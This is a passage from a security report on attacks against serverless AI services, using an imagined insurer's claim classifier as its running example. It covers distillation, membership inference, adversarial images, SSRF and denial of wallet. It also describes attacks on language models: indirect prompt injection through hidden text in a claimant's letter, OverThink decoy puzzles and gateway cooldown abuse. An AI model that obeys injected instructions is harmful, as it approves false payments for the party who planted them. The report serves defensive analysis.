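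These totals come to about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by their repetitive prompts, narrow subject matter and coordination across accounts. One proxy service controlled over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes a later Anthropic report that shows even more clearly why limits per account fail. Over ten days, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, which is fewer than six requests per account per day.

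Some campaigns try to extract the intermediate steps a model writes while working towards an answer. Companies hide these steps partly because they make good training data. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes a campaign that began in July and tried to make its models reproduce their hidden reasoning in visible form. The operators didn't break OpenAI's encryption or enter its databases. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and found related prompts from a cluster of over 15,000 users. OpenAI didn't disclose how many requests succeeded.

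The attributions deserve some caution. OpenAI linked a core group of the July accounts to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Moonshot has denied that distillation produced its Kimi K3 model, and that the Chinese government rejects the broader accusations. The accusers also compete with the accused, and Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that they face complaints of their own about using other people's work as training data.

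NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) backs the US companies' accounts. It names six Chinese firms and claims that distillation is the core of their development strategy. At least one detail can't be right, because the advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The published accounts give strong evidence that large-scale querying happens, but much weaker evidence of how far it improved any particular model.

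The agencies recommend better detection, sharing information between companies and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Altering answers is risky because a wrongly suspected customer gets worse results without knowing why. Detection also can't stop a company from buying conversation logs from other people's legitimate accounts.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported progress in protecting hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that, in the company's own automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The success rate for recovering reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

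The value of this protection is less clear. OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on a stronger model's work, one with the exact reasoning and one with only what users normally see. The copy with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, OKDIARIO reports, it stayed ahead only at the highest level of computing tested and fell behind at lower levels. Visible answers may therefore be enough for much of what a distiller wants.

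Hosted models have this problem because they are publicly available. When a model is also offered through several cloud platforms, a distiller can spread requests across them and the developer's own interface, so each company sees only part of the campaign.

Google says that extraction and distillation do not threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI services, but Pathade and colleagues list extraction as an attack on confidentiality. Google is writing about the risk to ordinary users, whose data stays private when someone copies a model. Extraction is an attack on confidentiality only if the term covers the model owner's secrets as well as the users'.

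### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular record. If the insurer trained a model only on claims it suspected of fraud, learning that a claimant's photograph was in the training data would reveal that the insurer had suspected that claimant. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, describe extraction as a leak from one model to another and membership inference as a leak from the model back to the data. NIST's taxonomy classifies both as privacy attacks.

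The attack works because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. An attacker might submit a claimant's photograph, get 0.99 for "dent", and guess that it was in the training data. But an easy photograph can score 0.99 even if it wasn't. In a stronger attack, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the photograph and some without, and checks which group's confidence is closer to that of the insurer's model. Doing this well takes computing power and data similar to the insurer's. The taxonomy classes an attacker who knows what kind of data the model was trained on as having gray-box access, so the table's "black-box" label fits the simple attack better than the stronger one.

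Average accuracy is a misleading way to judge membership inference attacks, as Carlini and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022). Suppose an attacker has 10,000 photographs, of which 100 were in the training data. One method correctly flags 60% of the 100 but also flags 40% of the others. That gives 60 correct flags and 3,960 false ones, so only about 1.5% of its flags are correct. A second method flags only 5% of the 100 and one in 10,000 of the others, which gives five correct flags and about one false one. The first method has the better average accuracy over the two groups, 60% against 52.5%, but the second does real harm to five people because most of its flags are correct. Researchers therefore measure how many true members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

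Membership inference has had modest success against large language models. Hayes and colleagues, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), trained reference models to attack target models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. The attacks beat guessing, but in realistic settings the probability that they ranked a random training text above a random text from outside the training data was below 0.7, where chance is 0.5. Many of the attacks' decisions about individual texts also changed with the randomness of training. The largest of these target models is small by current standards, and few outsiders could afford to train reference models for a bigger one.

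Some earlier membership inference results looked better than they were because the tests were flawed. Researchers often used texts from before a model's training cut-off as members and later texts as non-members. *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus et al., 2025) showed that a simple classifier can separate the two groups by their words alone, without querying the model.

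Some records may be at risk even when membership inference performs poorly on average, because a text is easier to detect if it is unusual or appears many times in the training data. Wang and Luan cite research in which poisoning the training data made a model much more vulnerable to membership inference, so an attacker who can contribute training examples has an advantage over one who can only query the model.

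Hiding the probabilities helps somewhat, but an attacker can still measure how much a photograph must change before its label flips. The strongest general defence is differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. A parameter called ε sets the strength of the protection. Ignoring a small correction term, the guarantee is:

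true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

With ε = 1, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most about 0.27% of the members. With ε = 8, the limit at that false-positive rate is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing, although the attack may still fail in practice. Stronger protection usually reduces accuracy, especially on rare classes such as write-offs, and makes training more expensive. Serverless hosting hardly affects any of this, because the leak is already in the model when the insurer uploads it.

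### What a fast reply reveals

*Priority-Aware Scheduler for Serverless Functions Provision and Load Balancing* (2026) explains that after a call, an idle environment stays available until a timeout set by the provider. A warm reply therefore suggests that someone used the function within that period. A competitor could use this to estimate how busy a small insurer is, and a burglar could use it to learn when a workshop's staff start work.

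Each request the attacker sends leaves a warm environment behind, which can hide whether anyone else has called. If the timeout is ten minutes, an attacker who sends a request every 15 minutes lets their own environment expire, so a warm reply means that somebody else called during the last ten minutes. A cold reply suggests that nobody did. Each request yields at most one yes-or-no answer, and it doesn't identify the caller.

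An attacker learns more from a warm reply when the function is rarely called. If calls arrive at random, the chance of at least one in the last ten minutes is 1 − e^(−10r), where r is the average number of calls per minute. For a function with one call an hour, the chance is about 15%, so a warm reply is informative. For a function with one call a minute, it is 99.995%, so a warm reply only confirms what the attacker could have assumed. *Serverless in the Wild* (2020), a study of a large cloud provider's records, found that 81% of applications averaged at most one call a minute, so many functions are quiet enough for the attack to be worth trying.

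Several things blur the inference:

- **Noise.** *Let's Trace It* (2022) measured a cold-start penalty of about 265 milliseconds for a simple function, which a slow network connection could hide. The gap of about three seconds for functions that load a model is much easier to see. Cold starts also vary by place: in Huawei's cloud they took up to seven seconds in one region and three in another, according to *Serverless Cold Starts and Where to Find Them* (2024).
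- **Provider policy.** In tests reported in *Serverless Computing* (2020), 89% of calls on AWS were cold but only 4% on Azure, partly because AWS discarded environments sooner. The attacker has to work out the timeout, and a provider can change it.
- **Background warming.** Many developers send their functions dummy requests or pay to keep environments ready. Warm replies then say nothing about real users. Some systems instead predict demand and warm functions in advance, an approach explored in *Managing Cold-start in The Serverless Cloud with Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2023). Those predictions come from past traffic, so a warm reply may still hint at when the function is usually busy.
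- **Scaling.** A cold reply can mean that nobody has called recently, or that so many people are calling that every environment is busy. During the hailstorm, an attacker could mistake the insurer's busiest hour for its quietest.

No independent test appears to have measured how accurately an outsider can reconstruct a real service's use from cold and warm replies. The attack is plausible against a rarely called function with a large model, but weak against a frequently called one.

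The simplest defence is to keep at least one environment warm, which also spares claimants the cold-start delay. However, the insurer would have to pay for idle capacity, which removes part of the reason for going serverless. It could instead delay every warm reply to match a cold one, but if the delay happened inside the function, the same load would need about ten times as many environments. Lambda's optional tenant isolation should also stop the leak between separate customers of an application, because a caller could no longer reach an environment that another customer had warmed, but it would cause more cold starts for everyone.

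## How can crafted inputs and events corrupt the service?

Anyone who can send the insurer a photograph can try to corrupt either the model's prediction or the code that handles the event. A claimant can doctor the picture so that the classifier labels a scratch "write-off", while the handler runs as the insurer intended. An attacker can also target the handler by sending an ordinary picture with a harmful file name or link. The taxonomy's table lists the first attack as an adversarial input and the second as event injection, and classifies both as black-box attacks on integrity.

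### Small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that alters the model's output. For images, researchers usually limit the change to any one pixel value to ε. If x is the original image and δ is the change, the attacker looks for a δ, with every entry between −ε and ε, that makes the model mislabel x + δ.

Tiny changes can have a large effect because a photograph contains so many numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1, and a full-scale change in any one would move the log-odds of "write-off" by 0.001, upwards for some and downwards for others. An attacker changes every number by 8/255, about 0.031, always in the direction that favours "write-off". The log-odds then rise by:

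150,528 × 0.001 × 0.031 ≈ 4.7

That raises a photograph's chance of "write-off" from 12% to about 94%. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the log-odds by only about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel out.

A real classifier is less regular, but the attacker still has to find which direction to change each pixel. Someone with white-box access can calculate all the directions at once from the model's gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the model's error. An attacker without this access has to estimate the directions by querying the model or use those calculated from another model.

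### Finding the directions from outside

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) presents an attack on endpoints that return only the winning label. Attacks of this type start with a pattern of small increases and decreases in pixel values across the image. The attacker strengthens the pattern until the label changes, then uses binary search to find the weakest version that still changes it. The attacker then reverses the pattern in one block of the image and keeps the reversal if a weaker change is now enough. This step is repeated with smaller blocks until the change falls below ε or the query budget runs out.

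Much of the improvement comes from a better first guess, which Liu and colleagues base on the picture's own mix of coarse and fine detail. Against ResNet-50, the first guess changed the label at an average strength of 0.078, compared with 0.363 for random noise. They had tight query limits in mind, such as fewer than 100 per picture. At the insurer's warm response time, 100 queries would take half a minute. Hiding the probabilities doesn't stop this attack. However, any wrong label counts as success, and a fraudster who needs "write-off" usually has a harder job.

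Attackers can avoid querying the victim model altogether by designing the picture on a different model and hoping that it also fools the victim. The other model can be a copy of the victim, as it was for Pathade and colleagues, but a copy isn't always necessary. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, used public models to attack GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They covered parts of a picture, asked an open-source model to describe the rest, and noted which covered parts changed the description most. They then concentrated their changes in those areas, using a collection of public image models to calculate the direction of those changes.

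Without any queries to the victim, the attackers made the commercial models describe a chosen scene instead of the real one in up to 93% of cases. With a limited number of queries, the best success rate rose to 97%. The changes were small, typically no more than about 3% of the brightness range. Both success rates are best results, not averages across the three models.

The result may not carry over to the insurer's classifier, which chooses among four labels rather than writing descriptions. Liu and colleagues warn that transferred attacks are much less effective when the models have different architectures. If the insurer adapted a public model, though, the original is an obvious one for an attacker to practise on. The handler's resizing step may also weaken a finely tuned pattern, unless the attacker allows for it.

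Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy call their attack black-box because they know nothing about the victim's internals, but this taxonomy classes it as gray-box because they have a similar public model to practise on. Anyone can download such a model, so the gray-box label does little to narrow down who could carry out the attack.

### Does statelessness make defence harder?

Pathade and colleagues claim that stateless, event-driven functions make it hard to build defences that learn from attack patterns. They present this as an experimental finding but report no comparison with a conventional server.

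An attacker searching for an adversarial example sends many nearly identical photographs. A defence such as Blacklight catches these near-duplicates by storing a compact fingerprint of each recent photograph. If the defence kept its fingerprints inside the function, in one environment's memory, it would miss the photographs sent to other environments. A query counter stored there would have the same problem.

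As with query counts, the insurer can keep the fingerprints at the gateway or in a shared database, so statelessness makes this kind of defence more expensive but doesn't prevent it. A ten-millisecond database lookup would add about 3% to the duration of a warm call, and the insurer would also have to protect data derived from claimants' photographs. Serverless AI Shield, the paper's own defence, looks for systematic probing across many calls, so its designers evidently consider the problem solvable.

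Keeping records doesn't catch every attack. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their attacks. An attacker who relies on transfer may send only one photograph, which leaves no pattern to find. For these cases the insurer needs a defence that works on a single photograph. It could train the classifier on adversarial examples, which usually makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs, or have an employee check every write-off before paying.

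Short-lived functions don't force an attacker to restart a search for adversarial examples, because every new environment loads the same model. *Serverless Computing* argues that such functions make attacks harder, because an intruder has no long-standing server to explore and must keep starting again. That argument is reasonable for an intruder trying to stay inside a machine.

### Event injection through the upload bucket

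When a partner garage uploads a photograph, S3 sends the event that triggers the insurer's function, and that event includes a file name the garage chose. A developer may trust everything in the event, including the file name, because the event comes from S3.

Suppose the garages name each file after a claim number, and the handler writes its result to that claim's record. A dishonest garage can upload a picture of a wreck under another customer's number and change that customer's claim, even though every component works as designed. The danger is more serious if the handler pastes the file name into a command that runs an image converter. If the name contains command syntax, the operating system may run the attacker's instructions with the permissions of the function's execution role. A filter on the insurer's web endpoint would miss both attacks because the upload never passes through that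 endpoint.

Queue messages create the same risk. If a field in the message determines which model file the function loads, anyone who can write to the queue can choose the model.

An attacker can also send an event from a place the developer didn't expect. *Guarding Serverless Applications with SecLambda* (2020) describes an application in which one function accepts a photograph from a logged-in user and stores it in a bucket. The new file triggers another function, which makes a thumbnail and saves it in a database. If the bucket were misconfigured to accept files from anyone, an attacker could trigger the thumbnail function without passing the login check, even though each function would behave normally. *FaaSMT* (2025) likewise considers attackers who alter the chain of function calls or the data that passes along it, even when the cloud provider's infrastructure is secure.

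The insurer can prevent most of this by not trusting file names. It can generate a random name for each upload and use the garage's login to look up the claim number in its own records. The handler should reject unrecognised names and never insert outside text into a command. An execution role with few permissions limits the damage if these checks fail.

### Prompt injection

Language models are vulnerable to a related attack that is harder to prevent. Suppose the insurer adds a function that runs whenever a claimant's letter arrives in a storage bucket. The function sends the letter to a hosted language model with instructions to recommend "pay", "reject" or "review", and the recommendation triggers a payment function. A claimant adds an instruction to recommend "pay" to the letter, in white text on a white background. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's instructions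 reach the model inside material it was only supposed to process.

Programming languages give developers reliable ways to keep a file name separate from a command. A language model, however, receives the insurer's instructions and the claimant's letter as one sequence of tokens. Training can make the model favour the insurer's instructions, but it can't guarantee that the model will ignore any in the letter.

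In an event-driven service, the next function may act on the model's reply without anyone reading it first. The reply may also become a new event that carries the claimant's text to functions not meant to receive outside input. The insurer can stop the text from spreading by rejecting any reply other than the three permitted words, but a false "pay" would still get through. It therefore also needs to withhold payment permissions from the function that reads letters and have a person approve large claims.

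The taxonomy's table has no row for prompt injection. The attack resembles adversarial inputs because the model gives the wrong output, and it resembles event injection because an outsider's data becomes a command. NIST's taxonomy lists it as a separate category.

### The LMDeploy flaw

In April 2026, a flaw in LMDeploy showed how much an attacker might reach with a single link. LMDeploy is an open-source inference server for language models and models that handle both text and images. A customer could run it in the container behind an on-demand inference endpoint, and any function that fetches a link could have the same weakness. The flaw isn't specific to serverless AI, though, because LMDeploy also runs on ordinary rented machines and companies' own hardware.

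A user can send LMDeploy a link to a picture. GitHub's *GHSA-6W67-HWM5-92MQ* (2026), the project's security advisory, reports that the server fetched these links without checking whether they led to internal addresses. An outsider could therefore make the server contact systems closed to the internet, an attack called server-side request forgery. One of those systems is the cloud's metadata service, which gives programs on a rented machine temporary credentials for the machine's role. LMDeploy didn't require an access key by default, so an attacker with only black-box access could potentially obtain credentials for the owner's cloud account.

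The advisory claims that the attacker receives these credentials, but its demonstration only shows the vulnerable code contacting a test address on the same machine. The metadata service replies with text, not a picture, so an attacker would also need some part of the software to pass that text back.

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that a vulnerable server set up as a decoy received the first attempt to exploit the flaw 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database. The project had posted the advisory on its own page three days earlier. The attacker made ten requests over eight minutes, trying to reach the metadata service, a cache, a database and an administrative port, and testing whether the server could contact an outside address. Sysdig found no public exploit code and suggests that language models can now write exploits from detailed advisories,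 but it offers no evidence that this attacker used one. The decoy also can't show whether anyone stole credentials from a real company.

The US National Vulnerability Database entry, *CVE-2026-33626 Detail*, lists LMDeploy 0.12.3 as the fixed version. In July, OSV's *LMDeploy Server-Side Request Forgery via HTTP Redirect Bypass* (2026) described a way around the new check that worked on versions up to 0.14.0. The server checked the original link but not redirects, so an attacker could submit a link to a public website that redirected the server to an internal address. The check recommended in the April advisory also examined only the original link.

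Restricting the network is safer than relying on a link check to catch every malicious link. Sysdig recommends blocking unnecessary outbound connections and requiring the newer version of Amazon's metadata service. To get credentials from that version, a program must first obtain a token, using a type of request that an image fetch can't make. Lambda normally supplies a function's credentials through environment variables, so an attacker couldn't steal them through the metadata service, although a forged request might still reach other internal systems.

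The flaw fits the taxonomy's event injection row most closely, because a crafted link makes the code do something its developer didn't intend. However, the table lists the impact of event injection as integrity, while GitHub rates the flaw's impact as high for confidentiality and none for integrity. Integrity is affected only if the attacker then uses the credentials to change something.

### Valid requests that corrupt other people's answers

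An attacker may be able to corrupt the service using only valid requests. To save work, inference servers process several requests together and reuse intermediate results, which they keep in a key-value (KV) cache. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested two popular servers, vLLM and SGLang, by varying the timing and combination of valid requests. In some cases a server reused cached results from the wrong request, and one user's answer contained a wrong value copied from another user's.

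The study reports 15 potential vulnerabilities, although its summary table adds up to 13. Seven involved corrupted results or failed separation between requests, and the servers' developers confirmed all seven. The tests, which used a small model with 0.5 billion parameters, show that an ordinary user can disturb other people's answers, but not that an attacker can choose a victim or control the content of the victim's answer. An ordinary Lambda environment handles one request at a time, so the insurer's classifier avoids this problem, but an inference endpoint or hosted model that processes requests together may not.

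## How can an attacker exhaust the service or its budget?

Every photograph sent to the insurer's endpoint occupies an execution environment for a time and adds to the insurer's bill. If an attacker's photographs take up all the available environments, the service delays or refuses claimants' requests. This is denial of service. If the platform starts enough environments for all the requests, claimants notice nothing, but the insurer pays for the attacker's requests. This is denial of wallet. The same flood can cause either, depending mainly on how far the service is allowed to scale.

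### The price of a flood

For an ordinary Lambda function, an attack costs the owner:

cost = number of requests × (price per request + memory in GB × seconds × price per GB-second)

A GB-second is one gigabyte of memory for one second. In its US East pricing examples, AWS charges $0.20 per million requests and $0.0000166667 per GB-second on standard x86 processors. Suppose an attacker sends 100 requests a second for 24 hours to a function with 2 GB of memory, and each request takes three seconds. That makes 8.64 million requests of 6 GB-seconds each:

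8,640,000 × ($0.0000002 + 2 × 3 × $0.0000166667) ≈ $866

Running time accounts for all but $1.73 of this, and the monthly free allowance would reduce the bill by less than $7. A large insurer might overlook $866, but a month at this rate would cost about $26,000.

The flood needs 100 × 3 = 300 environments at once. Lambda's default limit is 1,000, so it would reject no requests as long as claimants and the account's other functions needed no more than the remaining 700. The formula doesn't fit the newer Lambda Web Functions, because AWS bills those by request and active processor time.

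A model billed by the token can cost far more. On Amazon's Ergo, a request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs $0.0035. The same 8.64 million requests would cost $30,240, about 35 times the Lambda bill. If the attacker asked for long answers and got 8,000 output tokens each time, the total would be $224,640. The provider's rate limits might stop the attack well before then, but at these prices even a small flood is expensive.

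### The first simulations

Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, defined denial of wallet as "the intentional mass, and continual, invocation of serverless functions" that exhausts the victim's finances. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (Dorsett, Mann and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to 2008, when it was called "economic denial of sustainability" and concerned cloud computing in general.

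Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attack, so they estimated the damage. They imagined a botnet of 1,000 hijacked computers, each sending 2,000 requests an hour to a function that shrinks photographs. The function had 512 MB of memory and took 2.95 seconds per photograph. They estimated that the bill would reach roughly $40,000 after a month and between $400,000 and $500,000 after a year.

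They call this a slow attack that could pass for ordinary traffic. Each computer sends only one request every 1.8 seconds, though a customer who uploaded photographs at that rate for a month would look unusual. Together the computers send 556 requests a second, requiring about 1,640 environments. Under Lambda's current default limit, about two in five requests would fail, and the monthly charge for running time would not exceed about $21,600. The estimate therefore applies to an owner who has raised the limit, or to a platform with a higher one.

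A smaller attack could still hurt a young company. Kelly and colleagues describe a scenario in which a competitor slowly inflates a startup's traffic. The startup pays the bills, mistakes the traffic for real customers and borrows money to expand before the competitor stops the attack.

### How a cap changes the attack

The insurer can limit its losses by capping the classifier's concurrency. Since Lambda charges mainly for the time environments spend running, a cap limits the bill almost regardless of how the attacker designs the requests. These are the highest daily bills for a 2 GB function whose requests take three seconds:

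| Cap on environments | Highest daily bill | Requests handled per second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $144 | 17 |
| 300 | $866 | 100 |
| 1,000 | $2,886 | 333 |
| 10,000 | $28,858 | 3,333 |

The bottom row matters because AWS will raise an account's limit to tens of thousands on request, and a growing company may ask for the increase without thinking about attacks.

A cap of 50 would reduce the bill for the 100-request flood from $866 to $144, but Lambda would reject about five requests in six. Claimants' requests would fail as often as the attacker's because Lambda can't distinguish them, so the cap would turn denial of wallet back into denial of service. Garages that upload to the bucket would fare better, since Lambda queues events from uploaded files and retries them later.

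Without a special cap, an attacker who wants to shut claimants out has to fill all 1,000 environments. The classifier takes 0.3 seconds per request when warm, so this requires about 3,333 requests a second. An idle function is easier to block briefly. A burst of 1,000 simultaneous requests, still 20 times the number at which Pathade and colleagues reported disruption, would force Lambda to start 1,000 environments. Claimants would get errors for about 3.2 seconds while those environments loaded the model. After that, the environments would be warm, and the attacker would need about 3,333 requests a second to keep claimants out.

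Cold starts add little to the insurer's bill. Even if AWS billed the full 3.2 seconds, the burst would cost about 11 cents. The danger is that the insurer plans for normal traffic, in which cold starts are rare. AWS found them in under 1% of calls in production workloads. The insurer could keep 30 environments of 2 GB initialised all day for $21.60, plus the cost of any calls, but the attacker's requests could use those environments too.

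The flood can also disrupt services the attacker never contacted. If the classifier uses up the account's shared concurrency, Lambda will start rejecting calls to the insurer's payment function. The insurer can prevent this by reserving, say, 400 environments for payments. AWS doesn't charge extra for this, but other functions can't use those environments even when they are idle.

Pathade and colleagues class denial of wallet as an attack on availability. *Detection of Compromised Functions in a Serverless Cloud Environment* (Lavi, Brodt and colleagues, 2024) does the same, on the grounds that the attacker exhausts a resource, the budget. This classification makes most sense when the owner has a spending limit or runs out of money.

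### Rate limits, budget alerts and logins

Rate limits work well against a single source. Kelly and colleagues aimed an old flooding tool at an unprotected function on their own test platform and triggered more than 130,000 calls in an hour, or about 36 a second. A limit on requests from one address contained the attack. That limit would do little against 1,000 computers that each send one request every ten seconds, which is enough for the flood of 100 requests a second. A limit on total requests would contain that flood, but claimants would then compete with the attacker for the permitted requests, as they do under a concurrency cap.

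A budget alert doesn't block requests from legitimate users or attackers, so the damage depends on how long someone takes to respond. If the alert arrives at midnight and an engineer reads it at 8 a.m., the Lambda flood has cost another $289 and the flood of short requests to Ergo another $10,080. Dorsett and colleagues consider alerts useful against slow attacks but warn that staff who get too many will start to ignore them. The insurer could instead set a function to shut down automatically when spending reaches a threshold. That caps the loss, but an attacker could then shut down the service by driving spending up to the threshold.

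Authentication is more selective because it lets the insurer refuse strangers while still serving claimants. The insurer can also block an abusive account without affecting anyone else. But an attacker may be able to open accounts in bulk, as Kelly and colleagues point out, or may have stolen someone's credentials. Requiring a policy number before accepting a photograph would make fake accounts much harder to create, though a company that offers free trials to anyone has no such check.

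The cost of a rejected request also depends on where the service checks the login. If the function checks it, the insurer pays to start an environment even when the request is rejected. A gateway that rejects the request earlier avoids this cost, as long as the provider doesn't charge for rejections. Dorsett and colleagues cite a software engineer's 2024 account of an attacker who could add up to $1,300 a day to a victim's bill by sending requests that an S3 bucket rejected. In May 2024, Amazon stopped charging bucket owners for unauthorised requests from outside accounts.

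Lambda's tenant isolation mode, a privacy defence, makes denial of wallet worse. It gives each of an application's customers separate environments, and each environment created costs an extra $0.000167 per gigabyte of memory. With 2 GB of memory, that is more than three times the price of a three-second call. An attacker with many accounts could force Lambda to create at least one environment for each account.

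### Can a detector find the attacker's requests?

All these measures would work better if the insurer could recognise malicious requests. Dorsett and colleagues reviewed ten studies of denial of wallet, and several propose ways to do this. Gringotts (2022) collects measurements such as processor use, memory and running time from each function and checks whether the combination is unusual. It reportedly detects attacks in 1.86 seconds with over 95.75% accuracy and slows the function by less than 1.1%. DoWNet (2024), by Kelly and colleagues, turns request records into heatmaps and classifies them with an image-recognition network, with a reported accuracy of 97.98%. FODWNN-DoWAD (2025), another neural-network detector, reached 99.05%.

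These figures don't show which detector is best, since the studies used different data. A highly accurate detector may also not be useful when malicious requests are rare. A more serious problem is that much of the research relies on simulated attacks, because few companies have published records of real ones. A detector may learn patterns specific to the simulator, and a real attacker can copy customers' traffic.

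Lavi and colleagues built a detector that uses only the logs AWS already provides. On a test bed with two applications, it detected every simulated attack with a false alarm rate of 0.003. However, it is designed to detect functions that behave strangely after an intruder has taken them over. A flood of photographs makes the insurer's classifier run more often but otherwise normally, so the detector may not work as well against this attack.

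Companies may also have missed past attacks, since a slow attack that resembles business growth would be easy to miss. Dorsett surveyed Australian security and network professionals and found that 13.6% had heard of denial of wallet and none could confirm whether their organisation had been a victim. These percentages would fit a sample of 22 people, so they are weak evidence about the industry.

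### Inputs that take longer to process

An attacker can also do more damage with each request. Kelly and colleagues tested this on Lambda with a function that shrinks uploaded images to thumbnails. The function took 0.24 seconds for an image 540 pixels on each side and 9.9 seconds, about 41 times as long, for one 8,640 pixels on each side. The insurer can check an image's dimensions before decoding it. A limit on file size is less reliable because a blank image with very large dimensions can compress to a small file.

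Other inputs are slow to process because they exploit the code that reads them. Some text-matching patterns take exponentially longer to run as the text grows. In the "billion laughs" attack, a short XML document defines an item as ten copies of a second item, which is ten copies of a third, and so on, so a program that expands the first item tries to produce a billion copies of the last.

A time limit caps the cost of any one request. With a limit of 30 seconds and 2 GB of memory, the worst input costs a tenth of a cent. It also occupies an environment 100 times as long as an ordinary photograph does, so an attacker could fill 1,000 environments with about 33 such requests a second instead of 3,333. Slow inputs therefore help an attacker who wants to block the service even more than one who wants to inflate the bill. A shorter time limit helps, but one that is too short cuts off claimants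 whose requests trigger a cold start.

Some inputs are also unusually slow for neural networks to process. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) searched for inputs that would maximise a model's energy use and response time, and raised energy use by a factor of 10 to 200. Language models were much more vulnerable than image classifiers. An image classifier performs nearly the same calculation on every picture of a given size, whereas a language model does more work if unusual text splits into more tokens or leads to a longer answer. The attack therefore poses little risk to the insurer's classifier once the handler has resized the picture.

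An attacker can add more computation to reasoning models, which write intermediate steps before answering, because the number of steps varies so much. *OverThink* (Kumar et al., 2025) hid decoy puzzles in material that a model would consult to answer a question. The model worked on both the puzzle and the question but still gave a suitable answer, so the user had no obvious sign of trouble. The largest reported slowdown was 46-fold.

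If the insurer's letter-reading function used such a model at Ergo's prices, with 2,000 input tokens, 1,000 reasoning tokens and 500 tokens of visible answer, each letter would cost $0.0065. A decoy that multiplied the reasoning tokens by 46 would raise the cost to about $0.14, or 22 times as much. If the decoy were on a public web page that the model consulted for every letter, honest claimants would trigger the extra cost. Rate limits and logins probably wouldn't stop this, because the requests would come from legitimate customers. A cap on reasoning tokens would limit the cost, but the model might then reach the cap before it produced a recommendation.

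### Interference through a shared gateway

Companies that use several hosted models often put a gateway in front of them. The gateway gives each tenant (a team or customer) a key with its own quota and passes requests to one of several deployments (running copies of a model). When a deployment fails, the gateway stops using it for a short cooldown so that other requests don't fail too. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooldown Landmines*, found that one tenant could use this cooldown to block another.

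They studied LiteLLM, an open-source gateway whose cooldown lasts five seconds by default. Each tenant has its own quota, but all tenants share the cooldown records. The attacker is an ordinary tenant with a valid key and needs no access to the victim's key or the gateway's settings.

One attack uses requests that never reach a model. The attacker exceeds their own quota, so the gateway, LiteLLM, rejects their next request. If that request names a particular deployment, LiteLLM records the rejection as a failure of that deployment and puts the deployment into cooldown. With two main deployments, two rejected requests were enough to divert the victim to a backup. The attacker must know the deployments' internal identifiers. A response header can reveal one, but the researchers supplied the identifiers in their tests and didn't measure how hard they would be to discover.

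The other attack uses requests that the gateway accepts. A burst pushes the deployments over their own rate limits, so the gateway puts them into cooldown. The deployments may recover within a second or two, but the gateway keeps avoiding them until the cooldown ends. In one test, two simulated deployments could each accept eight requests in two seconds. Bursts of up to 16 requests never diverted the victim in ten trials, and bursts of 20 or more always did. When the attacker repeated the bursts during a 90-second run, 137 of the victim's 212 test requests failed, although the attacker was active for only about 4% of the run. The attacker's key had no quota in that run, but a separate test showed that an attacker could stay within a quota and still divert the victim.

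The harm depends on what the gateway does next. If it has no permitted backup, the victim gets an error. If it switches to a backup in another country, it may break the victim's rules about where data can go, as it did in all 20 trials of that setup. A more expensive backup would also turn the attack into a mild denial of wallet.

Gao and colleagues also changed a group's decisions this way. In a small test, five voters answered multiple-choice questions, four of them by consulting a language model through the gateway. Blocking those four left only the attacker's vote, which changed the outcome on all eight questions where another answer had previously won. Requiring at least three votes prevented the takeover, but the group then reached no decision.

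The researchers propose two repairs. The gateway can mark rejections caused by a tenant's own quota so that they never count against a deployment. It can also keep separate cooldown records for each tenant when a deployment reports too many requests, while still sharing records of genuine breakdowns. In five paired runs, separate records reduced the number of victim requests diverted after the deployments had recovered, from 54 out of 60 to none.

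The drawback of separate records is that each tenant must discover an overload for itself. With 64 tenants, this raised the median number of requests sent to overloaded deployments from 15 to 209. Shortening the cooldown to one second also restored the victim's service, but it let the attacker resume at the same time and doubled the number of attempts during an overload.

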